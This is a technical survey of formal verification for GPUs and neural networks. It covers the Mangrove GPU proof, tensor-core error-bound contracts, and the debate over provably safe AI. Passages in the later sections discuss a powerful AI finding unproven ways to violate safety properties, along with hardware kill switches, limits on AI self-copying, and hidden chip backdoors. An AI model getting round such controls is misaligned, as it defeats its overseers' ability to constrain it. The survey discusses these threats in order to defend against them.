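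Large parts of the existing proofs should be reusable. In a plain matrix kernel, rounding does not affect the arguments about addresses, barriers and copies, but the algebra would have to change. The FlashAttention proof relies on eᵃeᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ every time the kernel rescales its running sums. In float32 the two sides can differ, so a new proof would have to bound the error of each rescaling, including error from the GPU's exponential instruction. *LARK* compares kernels with the meaning of PyTorch operations, which brings it closer to TorchLean's graphs, but it also uses real arithmetic and would need the same change.

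## Mangrove: a GPU design proved to follow its instruction set

The missing theorem about a network on a GPU requires a proof that the chip follows its instruction set. Researchers proved this for small CPUs years before anyone did so for a GPU.

### Proofs from program to processor

CakeML is a programming language with a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the compiler translates a program through 12 intermediate languages. The compiler used to target only processors without correctness proofs, such as x86 and ARM, so its correctness theorem had to assume that the hardware behaved as modelled.

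Lööw, Kumar and colleagues replaced much of that assumption with a proof in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019). They built a small processor, Silver, and proved that it implements its ISA. A single theorem covers everything from the CakeML program to the processor. The theorem applies to realistic software, including compilers and proof checkers, and they ran their verified programs on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuitry. The processor proof uses a mathematical semantics for the hardware description language Verilog, so it assumes that the chip and the tools that translate Verilog into circuitry follow that semantics.

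*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) verifies a light controller that takes commands over Ethernet. Its RISC-V processor comes from Kami, a framework for proving hardware correct in Rocq. The paper warns that bugs arise when developers of neighbouring layers make slightly different assumptions, so both layers have to be verified against the same model of their interface. The theorem covers the system from the source language to the processor's inputs and outputs, assuming that the physical circuit and the attached devices match their models.

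Neither processor has to schedule groups of threads, which is a central task of a GPU.

### The design and its instruction set

Lee (2026), in *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*, presents Mangrove, a GPU with a Rocq proof that it refines its ISA. Mangrove uses RISC-V instructions plus six scheduling instructions from Vortex, an open-source GPU:

| Instruction | Effect |
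|---|---|
| `wspawn` | starts new warps |
| `tmc` | sets which threads of the warp are active |
| `pred` | switches off active threads that fail a condition |
| `split` | records that threads of the warp have taken different branches |
| `join` | brings those threads back together |
| `bar` | waits until a given number of warps arrive |

The proof covers any number of warps and any number of threads per warp, as long as both are powers of two greater than 1.

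In the ISA semantics, a warp consists of a number, a mask of active threads and a program counter. At each step, any one of the available warps runs its next instruction for all threads in its mask. If two of four threads take a branch, the warp splits into two parts with the same number and separate masks, and either part may run next. Vortex finishes one part before starting the other. Mangrove lets either part run, so one can calculate while the other waits for memory. But the compiler must then send both parts to the correct `join`, and Lee leaves a verified compiler for future work.

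Unlike this semantics, the hardware executes several instructions at once. It starts each one when its registers are free, so a later instruction can finish before an earlier one. It also merges the memory requests of a warp's threads where possible. It does not predict the outcome of a branch and execute past it before the outcome is known, as many CPUs do.

### Refinement as a relation between states

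Lee describes each hardware module as a labelled transition system, a set of states and the steps between them. Each step is either a call from outside, labelled with its arguments and results, or an internal step, which is invisible. A module's behaviours are its traces, the sequences of labels in its runs.

To prove refinement, Lee defines a relation between hardware states and specification states. The initial states must be related, and every step from a pair of related states must satisfy one of these rules:

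- If the hardware answers a call, the specification can give the same answer to the same call, and the new states are related.
- If the hardware takes an internal step, the specification can take zero or more internal steps to reach a related state.

For example, suppose a hardware memory holds its latest store in a buffer and copies it to the main array later. The specification is a plain array that each store updates immediately. Two states are related if the plain array equals the main array with the buffered store applied. A load returns the same value in both if the hardware checks the buffer first. When the hardware empties the buffer, the specification does nothing and the states remain related.

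Refinements of this kind can be combined, so a designer can replace a module inside a larger design with its specification, prove something about the simpler design and apply the result to the original.

### Specifying the core one instruction at a time

Lee wanted the processor core's specification to execute one instruction at a time and work with any memory system. But a simple specification would finish one load before starting the next, while the real core may send two load requests before it receives either response.

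Lee's solution is a tree of requests, with a branch for every response that each load could receive. Take three loads:

```
load r5 from address 100
load r6 from address 200
load r7 from the address in r5

after the core has sent the first request:

if r5 = 0    load 200, then load 0
if r5 = 4    load 200, then load 4
if r5 = 8    load 200, then load 8
...
```

The request for address 200 appears in every branch, so the core may send it before the first response arrives. The third request differs between branches, so it has to wait until that response selects a branch. The rule allows the core to send exactly the independent requests early, without recording which instruction reads which register.

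An earlier framework, Fjfj, solved the timing problem by letting the specification issue arbitrary loads and keep the results until an instruction needs them. This doesn't work for stores, because an arbitrary store would change memory.

For any state of the pipeline, Lee works out the tree of requests and responses that would follow if the unfinished instructions completed one after another. Lee then shows that the specification allows every trace of that tree.

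### Races and sequential consistency

The core specification also determines which requests may overtake each other. Loads and stores from one warp stay in order, but requests to control-and-status registers take a separate path. This allows one kind of weak behaviour:

```
x and the status register c start at 0

Warp 0                 Warp 1
a = load x             b = read c
write 1 to c           store 1 to x
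```

Mangrove can end with a = b = 1. For a single global order to produce this result, warp 1's store would have to come before warp 0's load, and warp 0's write to c before warp 1's read of c. Together with program order, these requirements form a cycle, so no such order exists.

Lee therefore defines a data race as a write to a status register while more than one warp is in use. A program with a data race has undefined behaviour. Every program with defined behaviour is sequentially consistent on Mangrove. The restriction hardly affects the intended use, where one warp writes the address of the kernel's arguments before starting the others, which only read it. But it forbids some programs that the hardware runs correctly, such as those in which warps exchange data through a status register and synchronize at a barrier.

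Ordinary loads and stores never count as races under this definition. Two warps can access the same address without synchronization, and memory remains sequentially consistent. PTX allows such loads to return old values. Mangrove can provide the stronger guarantee because it has one core and no data cache to hold outdated copies.

In the proof, the specification may lag behind the hardware, which already has later requests under way. This is harmless as long as no other warp can observe the difference. The specification catches up before the host, the computer that controls the GPU, reads the results.

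### From one kernel to several launches

Lee states the correctness of a kernel k as a Hoare triple {P} k {Q} about data memory. The triple also requires every execution in the ISA semantics to finish without undefined behaviour.

The main theorem extends this to a sequence of kernels. For each one, the host uploads data and a program, starts the kernel, polls for completion and downloads results. Suppose every kernel has such a proof and the host's uploads always turn a memory satisfying the previous Q into one satisfying the next P. Then each word the host downloads after kernel i matches the corresponding word in some memory satisfying Qᵢ.

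As written, the theorem treats each downloaded word separately. If Q only required two words to be equal, the host could read 1 from the first and 2 from the second, because each value occurs in some memory that satisfies Q. This doesn't matter when Q fixes the value of every output word, as it does in Lee's example.

### Vector addition in 22 instructions

The example is a kernel that calculates C[i] = A[i] + B[i] for all i below N. It uses integer addition, so there is no rounding. One warp of T threads does all the work, with each thread handling every Tth element.

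Seven instructions switch on all the threads and load the arguments, and the other 15 contain the loop and the exit. With four threads and six elements, the kernel runs as follows:

1. The threads add elements 0 to 3.
2. `pred` switches off two threads, and the others add elements 4 and 5.
3. No active thread has an element left. `pred` switches all threads back on, and the warp leaves the loop and ends.

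The precondition requires that the arrays are aligned, that the output does not overlap the inputs, and that N + T ≤ 2³², which prevents the index from wrapping around. Lee proves a lemma for each of the 22 instructions and others for when the warp is waiting for the scheduler. Each lemma shows that a next step exists, that it causes no undefined behaviour, and that it preserves the loop invariant. The invariant specifies the exact register values at each instruction and how much of C is complete.

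For termination, Lee uses three numbers, compared in order like the letters of a word:

(rounds left, distance to the end of the program, 1 if the warp is waiting for the scheduler, otherwise 0).

Every step makes this triple smaller. The jump back to the start of the loop increases the distance to the end, but it also reduces the number of rounds left, which is compared first. The triple cannot decrease forever, so the kernel finishes.

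The termination proof covers the ISA semantics but not the circuit. If the circuit got stuck and kept returning "not finished", the specification would still allow its trace. The end-to-end theorem therefore guarantees that any results the host obtains are correct, but not that the host will ever obtain them.

The example also leaves much of the design unused. It runs a single warp, so its proof doesn't have to deal with several warps competing for memory. The proof also starts from assembly code, while the CPU proofs start from a programming language.

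### Speed on an FPGA

Lee ran Mangrove on an FPGA at 125 MHz, about half the clock speed of Vortex, and compared instructions per cycle with a simulation of Vortex. Each GPU had one core with four threads per warp:

| Benchmark | Vortex, 8 warps | Mangrove, 8 warps | Vortex, 16 warps | Mangrove, 16 warps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| madmax (arithmetic) | 1.43 | 2.89 | 1.39 | 2.93 |
| vecadd (vector addition) | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
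| mstress (memory accesses) | 1.07 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| sgemm (matrix multiplication) | 2.20 | 0.94 | 2.01 | 1.77 |

On madmax and vecadd with eight warps, Mangrove does about twice as much work per cycle, which makes up for its slower clock. It falls behind on the memory-heavy benchmarks. Lee attributes this entirely to its lack of a cache, since each access to main memory takes about 120 cycles, but has not tested a version with one.

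On matrix multiplication, the benchmark most relevant to neural networks, Mangrove would take about 4.7 times as long as Vortex with eight warps and 2.3 times as long with 16, judging by the cycle counts and the difference in clock speed. The smaller gap with 16 warps shows that Mangrove hides delays as a GPU should, by working on other warps while one waits for memory.

### What the proof leaves open

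The circuit on the FPGA differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Lee wrote Mangrove in the hardware language Bluespec, translated it into Rocq by hand and proved the Rocq version correct. A verified compiler turns that version into a low-level circuit description, but for the FPGA Lee used the original Bluespec code and an unverified compiler. Lee also changed about ten lines of the scheduler to run the Vortex benchmarks. The measurements therefore depend on the hand translation, the synthesis tools, the scheduler change and the FPGA itself.

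The arithmetic, floating-point and branch units are parameters of the proof. If the addition unit returned 5 for 2 + 2, the refinement theorem would still hold, but for an ISA in which 2 + 2 is 5. The theorem covers which instructions run and where their results go, but not whether those results are numerically right. For sgemm, it could show that the right numbers reach the floating-point unit, but not that the unit multiplies or rounds them correctly.

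Libraries such as Flocq and FloatLib could define the correct results. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (Kan and Ertel, 2026) already defines RISC-V's single-precision instructions in Rocq, including rounding modes and exception flags. But someone would still have to prove that a floating-point circuit matches such a definition. The hardware proof in Kan and Ertel's paper covers only an integer arithmetic unit.

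### The distance to a commercial GPU

Mangrove also lacks many features that earlier proofs about NVIDIA GPUs had to model. It has no tensor cores or asynchronous copies. Its ISA semantics has no atomic memory operations, so even the ticket counter of Koska and colleagues could not run on Mangrove as written.

Lee expects that a verified cache or several cores sharing memory could be added without changing the core's proof, because the core specification works with any memory system. But if each core had its own cache, ordinary loads might return old values, and unsynchronized accesses might no longer be sequentially consistent. The system would then need a weaker specification, closer to the PTX memory model, and a new proof.

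Only chip makers could attempt such a proof for a commercial GPU, because the proof requires the hardware's source code. According to Lee, Arm reportedly adds assertions to its hardware code and uses model checking, an automatic search through possible states, to check whether instructions follow the ISA. Lee objects that such assertions are not formally linked to a single theorem of overall correctness.

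### Larger processors and proofs written by language models

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, address some of these difficulties for CPUs. (Janggun Lee is not the author of the Mangrove thesis.) Their cores predict branches, run loads early and delay stores in a buffer. The theorem covers any number of cores, all programs and many buffer sizes:

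n cores + data memory + instruction memory ⊑ RISC-V with weak memory,

where ⊑ means "refines".

In Mangrove's ISA semantics, each core executes instructions in order, but it can make a later store visible early by promising it. At each step, the core must be able to keep all its promises if it continues alone. This rules out the absurd result of program B in the section on PTX memory, because a thread that stores 1 only after reading 1 could not keep a promise to store 1 while the variable it reads is still 0.

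As in Mangrove, Lee and Kang's proof first replaces the complicated core with a specification that executes one instruction at a time. A second proof then connects several of these simple cores to shared memory. This suggests that a GPU proof could be extended to several cores in the same way, although Lee and Kang, like Mangrove, leave out caches and floating-point arithmetic. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that the hardware makes progress, and neither does Mangrove's.

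Language models wrote most of Lee and Kang's proofs, while the two researchers designed the initial specifications, invariants and hardware. One agent found that an intermediate specification allowed results that the simple core could not produce, then proposed the correct fix. In another case, an agent defined atomic operations so that their writes always came after the core's earlier stores, although the hardware can make such a write visible before those stores. Lee and Kang noticed the mismatch and suggested using promises for these writes too. Lee also used AI for many of Mangrove's proof scripts but wrote the specifications and the relations between states by hand.

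Other projects from 2026 suggest that writing proofs has become much cheaper:

- *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents helped port the verified compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks.
- *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a proof of xv6, a small operating system, with about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, some of them generated automatically. It starts from a model of the RISC-V ISA and does not verify a processor.
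- *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a compiler, a small multitasking system and a chip design built in seven days. The team submitted the design for manufacture but calls it modest, and it states its verification separately for each link.

None of these projects verified a GPU, so they give only a rough idea of how much work and computing a larger version of Mangrove would take. Lee and Kang's multiprocessor is the closest comparison, but they do not report how many hours or how much computing the proof took.

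## Whether a proof about a neural network needs a model of the silicon

A proof like Lee's for Mangrove needs the circuit design, so only NVIDIA could produce one for its own GPUs. This restriction matters more for claims about a neural network that depend on every bit a tensor core returns than for claims that would still hold if the chip rounded quite differently.

### Five kinds of claim

The most demanding claim is that a network returns particular bits. A proof of it has to cover the machine instructions the GPU runs, the bits each one returns and the order of every addition. The memory rules must also allow only one result. PTX is too high a layer for this proof because it leaves the tensor cores' rounding unspecified. But the circuit matters only through the bits it returns, so a complete list of an instruction's outputs would work as well as a proof about its gates.

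Often a user only needs to know that the outputs are within a certain distance of the exact result, or that rounding cannot change which class the network predicts. Proving either requires the same model of memory and the kernel, but an error bound can replace the exact model of the arithmetic.

Whether a kernel has data races depends on its addresses, branches and synchronization. A semantics of PTX that includes its memory model is enough to prove that a kernel has none, provided that the assembler and the chip preserve the synchronization. The proof can ignore rounding if tensor values don't affect branches or addresses, as in the kernels that Volta accepts.

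A customer who pays for a training run wants to know that the provider carried it out as agreed. As Badash and colleagues point out, a provider could cut corners by training for fewer steps. An auditor can check the record of this one run by repeating parts of it, without a theorem about all inputs. How much the auditor must know about the hardware depends on how the auditor compares the results:

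- The provider can switch off the GPU's non-deterministic features, which makes runs repeatable but often much slower.
- It can store its rounding decisions, which takes a lot of space.
- The auditor can accept small differences, but a dishonest provider might hide a harmful change within the tolerance.
- The auditor can reproduce the exact bits on a CPU, as Badash and colleagues do with their model of the GPU's arithmetic.

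In each case, the auditor learns nothing about the steps that nobody repeats.

The last claim is that a system never takes a forbidden action, such as opening a valve while the pressure is above a limit. One could try to prove this about the network for every input, which involves every layer of software and hardware down to the chip. Or one could put a small program between the network and the valve that blocks forbidden commands. The proof then has to cover that program, the processor it runs on and the absence of any other path to the valve, but not the GPU's arithmetic.

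### Arguments for modelling the circuit

A theorem about a network is only as reliable as the lowest layer it assumes to be correct. Lee criticizes earlier work on GPU semantics for leaving the link between the formal model and the hardware implicit, or assuming it. Hardware designs contain errors, such as the bug that Huang and colleagues found in the Rocket processor. If a multiplier returns a wrong result for one rare pair of inputs, random tests may never find the error, and a proof that assumes a correct multiplier can certify a network that fails when that pair occurs.

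Tensor cores have no public specification that a proof could rely on, so their manufacturer is free to change the order of addition, even if the change invalidates existing proofs.

Lee also sees a use for circuit proofs during hardware design. Engineers could change a verified chip, prove it correct again and see exactly how the change affects what programmers can rely on.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made an early call in AI safety for proofs that include hardware, in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful AI to run only on "provably compliant hardware", which provably meets a formal specification. One of their examples is a GPU that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules.

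Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof, and on the fact that computers have finitely many states.

This reasoning works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a proof of a true property. The proof might require checking more states than any computer could. The conclusion also covers only attacks that the axioms can describe. If an attacker reads a secret key from tiny changes in a chip's temperature, a theorem about a model without temperature is still true but doesn't rule out the attack.

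Besides a correct circuit design, Tegmark and Omohundro ask for formal models of the adversary's abilities, sensors that detect tampering, and bounds on the error from treating a physical device as a computation.

They don't expect most of the verified programs to be neural networks, though, because their inner workings seem too messy to verify easily. Instead, networks would discover algorithms, and AI systems would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, still recommends this approach and reports success rates of 82% for generating verified code in the language Dafny and 27% in Lean.

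Much of the hardware proof would then be about access. It would have to show that the GPU checks each program's proof correctly and that nothing can bypass the check. Tensor core rounding doesn't affect either requirement. It would matter only if the properties proved about the program depended on floating-point results.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, whose guarantees apply to an AI agent together with the physical components, hardware and software around it. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a limit on the probability that it violates it.

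The world model has to cover all effects that matter for the specification. If feasible, it should do this by allowing more behaviors than can really happen, as a specification does in refinement. A world model could therefore describe a GPU as a device that returns any result within a certain error bound, without describing its gates.

Later statements of the plan still include hardware. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, sketched a hopeful scenario, starting in 2025, in which chipmakers use AI to generate provably correct and secure chips. Progress on GPUs has been slower than in that scenario, and Mangrove is still far simpler than a commercial chip.

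The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. ARIA (2025) added software and hardware verification to the programme's planned tools. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants to extend formal models from pure software to systems that depend on microelectronics and physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

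### A contract that allows any order of addition

Most proofs about CPU programs model the instruction set and assume that the processor implements it correctly. This assumption is reasonable if the manufacturer publishes a precise specification and tests its chips against it. A program proof can then remain valid for a new chip design as long as the specification stays the same, whereas a proof about a circuit covers only that circuit's design.

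A contract for tensor cores wouldn't have to reveal the circuit or fix every bit. It could simply limit the error. Take one entry of a matrix product,

s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ.

Suppose that a chip rounds every product and every addition to the nearest representable number, in any order, without overflow or underflow. If ku is less than 1, the computed value ŝ satisfies

|ŝ − s| ≤ ku/(1 − ku) × (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ|).

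The bound holds because each rounding multiplies a result by a factor 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. Each product is rounded once and then goes through at most k − 1 additions, whatever their order, so it has at most k such factors in the computed sum. Together these factors are at least (1 − u)ᵏ ≥ 1 − ku and at most (1 + u)ᵏ ≤ 1/(1 − ku), where the last inequality uses 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u). Each product therefore changes by at most the fraction ku/(1 − ku), and adding up the changes gives the bound. Fused multiply-adds round less often, so the bound covers them too.

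Numerical analysts have used bounds like this for decades. The Lean library of Fountoulakis and colleagues includes selected material from all 28 chapters of Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*.

Now suppose that each score in a network's last layer is a sum of 4,096 products whose absolute values add up to 50. With u = 2⁻²⁴, ku is 2⁻¹², and the bound is

50 × 2⁻¹²/(1 − 2⁻¹²) = 50/4095 ≈ 0.0122.

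Rounding can shift each score by at most about 0.0122, so it can change the gap between two scores by at most about 0.0244. If a chip returns two scores further apart than that, exact arithmetic would rank them the same way. Another chip that meets the contract can also be off by up to 0.0122 on each score, so the gap has to exceed about 0.0488 to guarantee that every such chip gives the same ranking.

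A unit that truncates after every operation can make relative errors of almost 2u instead of u. Replacing u with 2u gives a limit of 50/2047, or about 0.0244, for each score.

For tensor cores, the earlier bound on alignment errors applies to each block. With N products per block and f fractional bits kept, a block loses less than (N + 1) × 2⁻ᶠ times its largest term, as long as the inputs are not extremely small. In this example, neither a product nor a running total can be much larger than 50. Converting the total to float32 costs at most another 50 × 2⁻²³ or so. If the kernel adds k/N blocks one after another, the total error is at most about

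(k/N) × ((N + 1) × 2⁻ᶠ + 2⁻²³) × 50.

With the block sizes and widths that Khattak and Mikaitis recovered for float16 inputs, this gives the last three rows:

| Unit | Limit for each score | Gap that settles the exact order |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to nearest, any order | 0.0122 | 0.0244 |
| Truncates after every operation, any order | 0.0244 | 0.0489 |
| V100 | 0.0366 | 0.0732 |
| A100 | 0.0168 | 0.0336 |
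| H100, B200 | 0.0080 | 0.0160 |

The H100 has a lower limit than ordinary float32 arithmetic because it converts the total to float32 only once for every 16 products. A contract with a limit of 0.037 would cover all the units in the table, although they return different bits.

This approach fails for the H100's native 8-bit instruction, which keeps only 13 fractional bits. The same formula gives an error bound of more than 25, half the sum of the absolute products. A kernel can reduce the error by taking the partial sum out of the tensor core after every 128 products and adding the partial sums in float32. That lowers the bound to about 0.8, which is still too high for many purposes.

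### Many layers and near ties

All these limits compare the chip's score with the exact sum for the inputs that the last layer receives. In a real network, these inputs already contain errors from earlier layers. Suppose each input can be off by η, and the absolute weights for each output add up to at most L. The layer can turn this into an error of Lη, and it adds its own rounding error of up to E. If the first layer's inputs are exact, the limit after n layers is

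E × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For E = 0.0122, the error bound after ten layers is 0.122 if L = 1 and about 12.5 if L = 2. The actual errors would probably be much smaller, because the bound assumes that every error points in the worst direction. Softmax and some other steps need separate bounds.

Two chips that both meet a loose contract may also rank two scores differently if the scores differ by only 0.005. In a language model that always picks the highest-scoring token, this can change the next token, and every later token depends on that one. A program could compare the gap between the scores with the contract's error limit and, if the gap is too small, recompute the scores more precisely or refuse to answer. The theorem would then cover every answer that passes this check.

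### Checking results and surviving faults

Another way to avoid modelling the GPU is to check what it returns. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that AI systems give each answer together with a machine-checkable proof. If the proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether a GPU made mistakes while producing it. We still have to trust the proof checker and its processor, but both can be much simpler than a GPU. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of 300 lines of Python, and the verified processor Silver can run proof checkers. However, many answers have no such proof, such as the claim that a photograph shows a cat, because nobody can state formally what would make it true.

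For matrix products there is a cheaper check. If Y = XW, the sum of each row of Y must equal the matching entry of X(W1), where 1 is a column of ones. For example:

```
X = 1 2      W = 5 6      Y = 19 22      row sums of Y: 41, 93
    3 4          7 8          43 50

W1    = (5 + 6, 7 + 8)                = (11, 15)
X(W1) = (11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)
```

If the GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the first row of Y would add up to 42 instead of 41, revealing the error. For 4096 × 4096 matrices, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 17 million and some additions. Two errors in the same row could cancel, but using random numbers instead of ones makes this unlikely. With floating-point numbers, the two sides differ slightly even when the GPU works correctly, so the check needs a tolerance based on an error bound, and it misses errors smaller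 than that tolerance.

Such checks also catch faults that no proof about a design can exclude. A correctly designed chip can have a manufacturing defect or wear out, and a stray particle can flip one of its bits. Engineers call it silent data corruption when the chip then returns a wrong value without reporting an error. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the float32 number 0.5 turns it into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last significand bit changes it by only 2⁻²⁴.

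Running a computation on two chips also helps. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail at a rate of at most 1/n². For example, if each GPU corrupts a given result with a probability of at most one in a million, both do so with a probability of at most one in a trillion.

But design errors do not cause independent failures, because two identical GPUs with the same faulty multiplier would produce the same wrong answer. Redundancy is therefore most useful against physical faults, and circuit proofs are useful against design errors.

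### Dickson's critique and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of bugs in its own code. This did not guarantee that the lander would land successfully, or that its computer would keep running if a transistor was defective. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

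The main objection is that some proofs would require models of the world that do not exist. Dickson argues that proving a DNA synthesis machine harmless would require simulating how its products affect a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the body's initial state precisely enough. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with such models.

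Another of Dickson's objections applies directly to GPUs. Even a flawless proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine in front of us matches the one in the proof. Its wiring may differ, or it may contain a defect or a hidden backdoor, and taking it apart to check would be impractical. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023) had noted a similar uncertainty about how well a prover can observe hardware, but called it relatively minor.

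A reader commenting on Dickson's essay calls the DNA example a straw man. The reader says the actual proposals include much narrower properties, such as a DNA synthesizer being unable to make certain pathogens, or an AI chip having a remote kill switch.

Omohundro also defends the narrower goal of designing systems so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break specified rules, for example by stealing cryptographic keys. Provable protections for AI hardware would allow firm limits on how much computing power an AI can use and on its ability to copy itself.

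These replies answer much of the objection about world models. A proof about a kill switch doesn't need a model of the human body or of tensor-core rounding. But the replies don't explain how we would know that a particular chip matches the proved design. In the version of this problem that Ammann lists as unsolved, people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in question. The thesis suggests building on zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and supply-chain security. It also proposes runtime monitors that compare observations with the mathematical model.

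An auditor can test a remote GPU's results without opening the machine by repeating part of the computation, but can't find a backdoor this way if the tested inputs don't trigger it.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

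### Which claims survive without the circuit

None of the five claims mentions a gate, so none needs a circuit model just to state it. The circuit becomes relevant when we want to prove, rather than assume, that the chip meets its contract. If we accept that assumption, the remaining question is how much detail about the arithmetic each claim needs:

| Claim | Exact model of each instruction | Error bound only | Rounding ignored |
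|---|---|---|---|
| The network returns particular bits | Can be proved | Lost | Lost |
| Rounding doesn't change the winning class | Can be proved | Can be proved, except for near ties | Lost |
| The kernel has no data races | Can be proved | Can be proved if tensor values don't affect control flow or addresses | Same condition |
| The repeated training steps match the record | Exact comparison | Comparison within a tolerance, which can hide small changes | Lost |
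| A separate program blocks every forbidden command | Can be proved from a model of that program's processor | Same, because the GPU's arithmetic doesn't matter | Same |

For most of these claims, a published and well-tested contract for tensor cores would therefore be more immediately useful than a circuit proof. A circuit proof would add the most where tests are weak, such as for rare inputs that an attacker can choose or bugs that depend on the timing of many threads.

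Even with an exact model of the whole chip, we would not know which behaviour is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally. A rule about a valve may fit on one line that gives a pressure and a limit. But if a chatbot must not mislead people, we could know every bit of its output and still have no definition of "mislead" to test it against. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.
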